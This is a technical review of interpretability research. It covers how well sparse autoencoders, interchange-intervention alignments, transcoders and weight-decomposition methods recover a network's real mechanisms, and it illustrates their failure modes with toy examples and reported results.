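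Newer SAE designs have had mixed results. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of 0.6, about double that of other SAEs with similar sparsity, and an isolation score of 0.65, also higher than the others'. The two scores average about 0.63. If the definitions match those of Huang and colleagues, the other SAEs averaged less than 0.5, which is worse than swapping nothing. *C2R* (2026) adds a constraint to SAE training that reduces feature splitting and absorption, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same, so the features were no easier to swap separately. Both results compare SAEs only with other SAEs, so they do not show whether the gap to supervised subspaces has closed.

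### Supervised feature dictionaries

Supervised subspaces are hard to compare with dictionaries because they are different kinds of object. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a supervised dictionary instead. They used indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Each prompt has three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the two names first appear.

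The feature for a value such as "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. Each activation is then approximately a sum:

activation ≈ overall average + recipient feature + giver feature + order feature

To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, an experimenter subtracts the Mary feature from an activation and adds the Alex feature. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same token as it does when given the activation from a real prompt about Alex.

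To make the comparison fair, Makelov and colleagues edited activations by removing one SAE latent and adding another. They did not require these latents to match the supervised features, since an SAE might represent the task in a different but equally useful way. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, a composed dictionary, with about 100,000 latents to cover every combination of two names and an order, could score perfectly by replacing the entire activation in a single edit.

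Ordinary SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs, gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs, came close to it. SAEs with directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their random SAEs matched trained ones on a test of causal editing.

Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs only on prompts for this task, and set the TopK SAEs to use three latents at a time, the number of attributes. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task. An SAE can therefore learn features that are nearly as easy to swap as supervised ones, at least when its data and sparsity suit the task. A general-purpose dictionary has to cover everything the model does, which may partly explain why SAEs did so poorly in *MIB*.

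### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and badly wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, and connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output. Then look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
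4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute (A and B) or C, where each of A, B and C is true half the time. One subspace seemed to encode the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The graph separated inputs where "A and B" is false from inputs where it is true. When it is false, the answer is simply C, which suggests that the subspace encodes only C. If so, swapping it would give the wrong answer only when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". This happens 19% of the time, so the IIA should be about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

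Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They eventually recovered the whole computation and concluded that the network did not use the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C).

The method also worked on Google's Gemma 2 2B, which answered questions about a list of ten people and their drinks. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis held for people near the start of the list and at the very end, but failed for those in the middle. Interchange intervention accuracy was 90% on new prompts selected by a classifier that used position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder latents.

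The results on RAVEL were much worse. Li and colleagues trained MDAS to isolate the language of each city in Llama 3.1 8B, and it reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Bucketing found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The rest had a very low IIA. The subspace therefore did not encode language in general, even though MDAS was the strongest method in the original RAVEL comparison, which used a different model.

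The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping the language of two Spanish-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The same problem affects the bucket in which "A and B" is true, because the answer there is always true. Success on a bucket is good evidence for an alignment only if the variable takes different values within that bucket.

Li and colleagues note that the method needs a starting hypothesis, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. With several interacting variables, large buckets may be hard to find.

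### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of abstraction allows any invertible function. Dropping the restriction to rotations can raise scores considerably. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear functions located variables substantially better in a competition based on *MIB*.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed why such gains are hard to interpret. They proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values from real inputs, including values that earlier swaps have changed. It needs five assumptions:

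- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate in a suitable layer, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

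These conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost always meet the condition on information at the start of training, if the calculations are exact. The condition on outputs can fail in theory, because a model's final layer may be unable to rank some tokens as the most likely, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the algorithm into the alignment map. The map first rewrites the activations so that each coordinate on its own identifies the entire input. This is possible because there are only countably many activations, and a single real-valued coordinate can take uncountably many values. Since the input determines all the algorithm's variables, each variable can be read from its own coordinate.

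A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into an activation, but nothing so far determines which one. In the proof, the map is defined to give an activation from which the network produces the same output as the algorithm would after the swap. There are uncountably many such activations, so the map never has to use the same one twice. The network now agrees with the algorithm after every swap, but only because the map was built using the algorithm's outputs.

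A much simpler map can have the same effect in the coloured shapes example. Suppose the later layers read the colour and ignore the shape, and someone proposes a needlessly complicated algorithm. It first computes a variable called match, which is +1 for red squares and blue circles, and −1 for red circles and blue squares. It then multiplies match by shape to get the colour.

The map (colour, shape) → (colour × shape, shape) aligns this algorithm with the network perfectly. For example, take a red square as the base and replace its match with the −1 from a red circle. The algorithm predicts −1 × 1 = −1, or blue. The map converts the new coordinates (−1, 1) back into the activation (−1, 1), and the network also outputs blue. The two agree on every other swap too, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network never multiplies. The multiplication happens when the map converts the coordinates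 back into an activation. If the map must be a rotation, the highest possible IIA for match is 62.5%, compared with 50% by chance.

### Perfect alignment with random networks

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Finding one from limited data might still have been infeasible, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps with invertible neural networks of different sizes.

The first task was to compare two pairs of objects. A rotation reproduced the earlier result that the IIA falls sharply in the last layer. With a large non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the variables disappeared. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%. But for an algorithm whose variable was the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the maps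 were too small.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on predicting who receives an object. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task and so don't meet the proof's final assumption.

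Simpler maps began to work as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy on the task much more closely than the large maps' IIA did.

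This pattern suggests that training makes the relevant variable easier to read and change, and that the linear map detects something real in the network. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

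### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

Even a linear swap can produce the right output through an unusual mechanism. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued in a 2024 paper, summarised by Sutter and colleagues, that swapping a subspace can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the subspace seems to encode.

For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first and third both hold the colour, as +1 for red and −1 for blue, but only the third affects the output. The second is always 0 in normal use, so it has no effect. Red is (1, 0, 1), with an output of 1, and blue is (−1, 0, −1), with an output of −1.

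With red as the base and blue as the source, swapping the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (0, −1, 1). The output is −2 + 1 = −1, which matches the algorithm. The IIA for colour along this direction is 100%. But the third coordinate, which normally carries the colour to the output, still has its value for red. The swap used the unread copy of the colour to push the second coordinate away from 0, and this overrode the normal pathway.

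Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the direction (1, 1, 0) does control the output, so it can be used to change what the network does. But it doesn't correctly explain how the network normally processes colour, because the second coordinate normally plays no part. Judging a feature by how the network uses it requires that explanation, so the objection still matters for that purpose. If a swap produces an activation unlike any that real inputs produce, it may be relying on a dormant pathway, but this is not proof, because ordinary swaps can produce such activations too.

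### Which controls help

An easy control is to run the same search on a random network. If the search succeeds there, success on the trained network means little. In their original paper, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not beat chance on small random networks, but its IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. So even a search limited to rotations can exploit random structure if the hidden layer has enough dimensions.

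Testing on new inputs helps if they are different enough from the training inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but many of the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues used completely different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, while on the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the random model had memorised facts about particular names.

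Testing on new inputs cannot always rule out a wrong algorithm, though. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to solve the same logic problem, one using the formula (A and B) or (B and C), and the other using the equivalent formula B and (A or C). They then tested both algorithms on each network. With linear maps, the IIA at the second layer was close to 100% for the correct algorithm in both networks, and about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100%, even though the test inputs were random vectors and so almost certainly new.

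This experiment is the best evidence in favour of linear maps, because the right answer was known in advance. But the networks were small and had been trained to store the variables in separate groups of neurons, which a linear map can easily find. Language models may store some variables in ways that are harder for a linear map to find. Using a linear map also doesn't guard against dormant pathways. In some Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

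Limiting the map's complexity more gradually is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary. Researchers can plot interchange intervention accuracy against the size of the map and prefer an algorithm that does well with a small one. They had the same argument years earlier about probes, classifiers that read information from activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed several ways to balance accuracy against complexity but never settled on one.

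A dictionary trained without labels gives the experimenter far less freedom to build the algorithm into the alignment, because its latents are fixed before anyone proposes an algorithm and the experimenter can only choose which ones to swap. An SAE with an IIA of 80% could therefore be better evidence than a non-linear map with an IIA of 100%. But the experimenter can still overfit when choosing among thousands of latents, so SAEs also need held-out tests and random controls.

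The most informative comparison is probably between rival algorithms, using the same kind of map, the same amount of data and new inputs. In the logic experiment, the wrong algorithm scored 75%, which would have looked respectable on its own.

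## When the output matches but the mechanism does not

Interchange interventions test an algorithm that a researcher has written down. A transcoder is also a proposed algorithm, since it describes how an MLP block turns its input into its output, but its training loss checks only the output. The same output can come from a different mechanism, just as two programs can sort a list correctly using different steps. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) asks whether a replacement like a transcoder is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it works in the same way as the part of the network it replaces.

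The problem is less serious for SAEs, because they describe what an activation contains. If an SAE's latents rebuild the activation accurately, that description is true, even if the later computation looks complicated in those terms. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can have interpretable latents and a low error and still be wrong about how the network computes its output. The mistake may show up only on inputs unlike the transcoder's training data.

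Faithfulness is also different from simplicity. If a network computes with a continuous quantity and a transcoder approximates it with hundreds of separate latents, the description is harder to understand but can still be faithful. A sparsity penalty favors simple descriptions, including unfaithful ones.

A transcoder for a single block can differ only so much from the block's mechanism, because it has to predict the block's real output after one nonlinear step of its own. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. But a toy example shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful even within one step.

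### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah's toy layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons for each number are enough to do this exactly:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly these neurons, with one latent for each.

Olah then added a repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that activates on p and writes p to the output. The latents for the first three numbers stopped activating on p. The original layer handles p like any other input, so the transcoder memorised something that the layer did not. The extra latent would be correct if the network had memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts.

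The transcoder memorises p because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. On p, the faithful transcoder needs three latents, each at strength 1, for a total of 3. If every latent's output direction has length 1, a single memorising latent can write p at a strength of √3, or about 1.73. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorising latents formed.

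A simplified version, for inputs that are never negative, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the transcoder computes the first output as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and the second and third outputs in the same way, with the numbers swapped round. The last term is the memorising latent, which all three outputs share.

| First three inputs | Correct output | Transcoder's output | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, memorising |
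|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The transcoder is exact on p and on inputs where only one of the three numbers is non-zero, but it fails completely on (1, 1, 0). This failure barely raises the training loss if the data are sparse. For example, if each number is non-zero 5% of the time, two or more of the first three are non-zero on only 0.7% of ordinary inputs.

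### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, differs between the original layer and the transcoder even at p. A small change to the first input changes only the first output in the original layer, but it changes all three outputs equally in the transcoder because they all depend on the memorising latent.

| Derivatives at p with respect to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Original layer | Transcoder |
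|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah has a more general reason for using the Jacobian. In a ReLU layer, it is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. It therefore reflects which weights the layer uses on each input. It is also unaffected by arbitrary changes, such as reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

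Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

At p, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the output error is zero. The downstream reconstruction loss for end-to-end SAEs compares activations, so it would not detect this difference. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so Olah multiplies each Jacobian by a random vector v and compares the results. If every entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the average squared difference equals the full penalty. In the example, the squared difference is 12 when all three entries of v have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, for an average of 6.

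In Olah's experiment, this penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

However, a transcoder can match the Jacobian without being faithful by adding latents with large gradients and very negative offsets, so that they are barely active. In the example, it could keep the memorising latent and subtract ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1.99) from the first output, with similar corrections for the other two. The Jacobian at p would match exactly, and each output would be off by only 0.01. The strengths would add up to about 1.76, still well below the faithful transcoder's 3. But four latents would be active instead of three, so a penalty on the number of active latents would favour the faithful transcoder. Olah used a penalty that levels off as strengths grow, which makes it more like a count, and found that this helped significantly.

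A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. If a network stores features in superposition, one feature might be spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value (the amount by which a matrix stretches one of a set of perpendicular directions) for the feature, and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that matched all ten would be modelling interference. It is unclear how closely the Jacobians should match, and Olah presented the method as a preliminary result on a toy problem.

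### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more room to be unfaithful, because its latents read from one layer and write to several later ones. Another group of researchers demonstrated this with a network they built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

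and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents in the first layer and none in the second. Only eight latents activated on any input. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder therefore represents the second layer as computing nothing, but the original network cannot give the answer without that layer's single neuron. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, and the one for the second layer correctly read e, f, g and h.

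The loss favours the shortcut because once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little penalty, and in a TopK design it adds none. Other designs penalise the length of the single vector formed by joining all the latent's output vectors end to end. Writing equally to N layers therefore incurs √N times the penalty of writing to one, while N separate latents would incur N times the penalty.

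The same bias seems to affect language models. In GPT-2 small, the group's cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The group also compared existing transcoders of both types for Gemma 2 2B on the text of a well-known software licence, which the model completes from memory with "sell". The separate transcoders included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and none of 20 controls, and changing their strength made the model predict "selling" instead. The group found no matching latents in the cross-layer transcoder, which made the completion look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism here, so that explanation could still be right, but the verb latents' effects on other text suggest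 that it is incomplete.

One suggested fix is to penalise each output vector separately. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active latents were spread across layers.

### Is faithfulness more than correct behaviour on new inputs?

Another commenter on the Boolean example cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1. A third asked why the missing step mattered, given that a single layer can compute the whole function. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still be different. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

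The Boolean network supports this reply. A single layer can compute i as the sum of four terms, one for each input that makes the answer true:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This equals the two-step formula for all inputs between −1 and 1, so no test in that range could tell them apart. Matching the Jacobian of i with respect to the inputs would not help either. The formulas do differ on some larger inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the two-step formula gives 1 and the one-step formula gives 0. (The trained transcoder might fail sooner, since its latents need not follow this formula exactly.)

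An intervention distinguishes them. If a and c are true and b and d are false, setting e to 0 in the original network changes i from 1 to 0. The one-step account doesn't include e, so it predicts no change. Anyone who wants to edit the network needs to predict such changes correctly, even if they only ever use ordinary inputs. The disagreement partly depends on whether "behaviour" includes what happens when someone changes the network's internals.

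### Splitting up the weights

Removing a transcoder latent changes the transcoder, but there may be no change to the original network's weights that has the same effect. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting up the weights themselves:

all the network's weights = component 1 + component 2 + …

Removing a component then means subtracting it from the real weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching a network's weights is a stricter requirement than matching its behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

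The sum alone is too easy to satisfy, since a researcher could call the whole network one component. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require that the network need as few components as possible on each input, and that each component be simple. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, repeats the following steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
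2. Add up the components with the largest contributions and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring the output closer to the original, while penalising any difference between their full sum and the real weights.
4. Penalise active components for spanning more layers or more independent directions than necessary.

They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model that represents five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when a particular feature is present, so the columns are the natural components. The method recovered the columns' directions almost exactly (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but made them about 11% too short. In a second network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and the method found one component for each function. Removing half of the components barely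 changed the output if the relevant ones were kept.

The method was expensive and fragile. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the experimenter had to guess how many would be active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full components with pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix W:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation along the direction v and writes along the direction u. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

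A small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and runs the altered network. The loss is:

squared error in the weights + β₁ · output error + β₂ · output error with one layer altered at a time + β₃ · Σ gᵖ

The last term, where p is a fixed positive power, pushes the predicted importances towards zero. But if the prediction is too low for a subcomponent that matters, the random multiplier will often weaken that subcomponent and damage the output.

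On the toy model of superposition, the newer method recovered the directions and lengths of the columns to within about 1%. It also worked on a version with an extra layer that copies its two-dimensional input, where the older method failed. In the network with 100 functions, the older method had split the matrix after the neurons into about 100 parts, but the newer one showed that the matrix worked as a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the older result to a poor choice of the number of active components. So even in a toy network, requiring the components to add up to the weights does not guarantee that they are the right ones.

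### Removing parts in any combination

The random multipliers test whether the unimportant components can be removed in any combination, including partially. Suppose that on some input one component raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

If a decomposition only has to give the right output with its unimportant components switched off, it could memorise the data, like a dictionary with one latent per input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a case in which every training input gets its own component, with weights chosen to give the right output when only that component is switched on. A stricter test that leaves some of the supposedly unimportant components on would reject this decomposition, because they would ruin the output.

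Random combinations may miss the most damaging ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which also uses gradients to search for the partial removals that change the output most. It has two other new parts:

- A remainder for each matrix makes the sum exact. The training keeps it small, and the network must work without it.
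- A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

The method decomposed 28 million of the 67 million parameters in a four-layer language model, excluding only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents stayed in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Giving the method up to eight times as much capacity did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their latents.

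An example shows how much the adversary matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, first without the adversary and then with it.

| Subcomponents marked important | Probability of "her", others off | Others partly on at random | Others partly on, chosen by the adversary |
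|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without the adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with the adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries information about a female subject from "princess", and the other uses "lost" to suggest a pronoun. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so this account holds for at least one new input. But it omits whatever keeps other pathways from promoting different words. A probability well above the original model's is a sign that something is missing.

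The larger set may be too large, though. An adversary can add up small amounts of interference from parts of the network that play no real role, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which demanding complete robustness would rule out a sensible decomposition. Superposition causes the same difficulty for Jacobian matching. Their own decomposition is far from completely robust. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps.

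The reconstruction is also imperfect in ordinary use. The original model's cross-entropy loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on and 2.94 with only those of non-zero importance, a level the original model reached about 12% of the way through its training.

### Coloured shapes again

Splitting up the weights does not fully solve the problem of the coloured shapes either. Suppose the next matrix copies colour to one variable and shape to another. Its natural components are one that reads colour and one that reads shape, and both are important for every object because every object has a colour and a shape.

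The same matrix is also the sum of two other components:

- ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ, which reads colour + shape
- ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ, which reads colour − shape

A red square is (1, 1), so the first component copies it and the second outputs zero. The same is true of a blue circle. For the other two objects, the second component copies the input and the first outputs zero. Each object therefore needs only one component, and the other can be removed by any amount without changing the output. This pair adds up exactly to the weights, survives every adversarial removal, and has half as many active components per object as the natural pair. The loss would favour it even if the later layers used colour and shape separately.

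Different data could reverse the result. If many inputs had a colour but no shape, the natural pair would need one component for each of those inputs and the alternative pair would need both. The components therefore depend on which features occur together, as an SAE's latents do. The alternative pair is another valid way of writing the same matrix, so it gives the right output on any new input when both parts are present. In Olah's terms this is a failure of simplicity, but the alternative pair is still the wrong decomposition for anyone who wants to edit colour alone.

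### How far weight decomposition scales

Attention layers were a weak point of earlier methods, but the decomposition of the small language model handled them well. It traced previous-token attention to one pair of subcomponents whose effects span several attention heads. Decomposing a language model also requires judging importance in context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where a predictor that looks at each token separately would have to rate both uses of "bank" as equally important. The adversarial method's predictor is a small transformer that can take the other tokens into account.

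To test practical use, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They had chosen a task on which they expected the edit to work, and it did. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, but fine-tuning on ten examples disrupted unrelated text more than the manual edit did.

The LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. An author conceded in the comments that the approach would have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

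Later results are less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the adversarial method to single matrices from larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. Its accuracy was 20% for subcomponents from Gemma 2 2B and 22% for those from Qwen3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing subcomponents chosen for their effect on a particular feature was no more precise than removing random ones. The comparison covers only one matrix per model, and a rival method's developers ran it, so better tuning might improve the results.

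Cao and colleagues' own method trains an SAE alongside the weight components and uses each latent to switch one component on or off. It learns to reproduce the matrix's output directly, so the training signal need not pass through the rest of the network. Accuracy on the same test was 62% and 57%, and removing selected components was 2.7 and 6.7 times as precise as removing random ones. However, they dropped the requirements that the components add up to the weights and survive removal in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret and edit in large models, but there is less reason to believe they are the network's own mechanisms.

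Other researchers have rewritten each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. This method keeps the description close to the original weights and needs little data, but it does not test whether the parts can be removed in any combination.

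## Choosing features so that few of them interact between layers

Methods that split up the weights take the network's computation into account from the start, but they have struggled with larger models. Other researchers still look for features in the activations, but they include the next layer in the search and favour features that each affect only a few features there. They aim for sparse interaction between layers, which doesn't guarantee that the features' effects add together.

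### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, made an early attempt. Their method starts at the last layer, where it only rotates the activations onto their principal components, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, it follows these steps:

1. Subtract the average activation and rotate the rest onto the principal components.
2. Drop components with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening.
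3. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened coordinates.
4. Stack the Jacobians from all inputs into one tall matrix, and find its singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them.
5. Use these directions as the features. Drop any with a singular value near zero, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that features with more influence on the next layer are larger.

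This solves some of the earlier toy problems. Suppose the activation is (±10, ±1), and the next layer ignores the first coordinate and triples the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, so both coordinates are the same size. The singular values are then 0 for the first coordinate and 3 for the second, so the method drops the first. For the block that computes x², the method would replace the ten neurons with a single feature proportional to the output.

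The coloured shapes are harder for this method. If the later layers depend more strongly on colour than on shape, the singular vectors are colour and shape. But if the layers depend on both equally, the two singular values are equal, and the method could return colour + shape and colour − shape instead. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for a single input, but they have no proof that this holds for a whole dataset.

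### Drawing a graph with integrated gradients

To measure how much one feature affects another, Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Integrated gradients average it while all the features grow together from zero to their actual strengths:

attribution of next-layer feature i to feature j = fⱼ × average of ∂Fᵢ/∂fⱼ at αf, for α from 0 to 1

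Here f is the list of feature strengths and F is the function that computes the next layer from them. The attributions for each next-layer feature add up to its value. Each edge's weight in the graph is the root mean square of its attribution over the data, because positive and negative attributions would cancel in a plain average.

The graph shows which features a later variable uses, but not whether their effects add. For example, the red-square neuron, ReLU(colour + shape − 1), computes an AND. Bushnaq and colleagues treat constant offsets as an extra feature that always equals 1, so on a red square the attributions are 1 for colour, 1 for shape and −1 for the constant. On the other three objects they are all 0. The edges from colour and shape are the root mean squares of these attributions over the four objects, which are both 0.5. A variable that averages colour and shape also has edges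 of 0.5 from each, even though it is additive.

Bushnaq and colleagues test how sparse the interactions are by removing the weakest edges first and counting how many edges they need to keep to preserve the network's performance. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i in the next layer, they recompute i with j set to zero and leave the other features in that layer at their normal values.

### Results on toy networks and language models

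Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with plain principal components on five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. The method was better at excluding directions that the network did not use. In the middle layer, they found about 14 unused directions among the principal components of the five networks, and only three among the new features. The new features also needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP block in only three. The new features were no easier to interpret, and an algorithm that looked for separate modules in the graph did not find them reliably.

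The clearest success was on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, which show six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Interactions were sparser than with principal components in every layer of all five networks. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this feature to its average value for the image's true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This required the correct label, but the improvement shows that the later layers use the feature.

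The method failed on GPT-2 small. The first four features encoded the token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove between 80% and 95% of the edges before the cross-entropy loss rose by 0.1, but the same was true when they used principal components as the features. They found no separate modules. They judged that even increasing the share of removable edges from 80% to 90% would not have made the graph useful for their purposes.

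They suspect the cause was their assumption that a network has no more features than dimensions. This is plausible because in the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method could return only two directions, so at least one would have to mix several features. A mixed direction would then seem to interact with everything its features affect. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream, while Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE for it had about 26,000 live latents.

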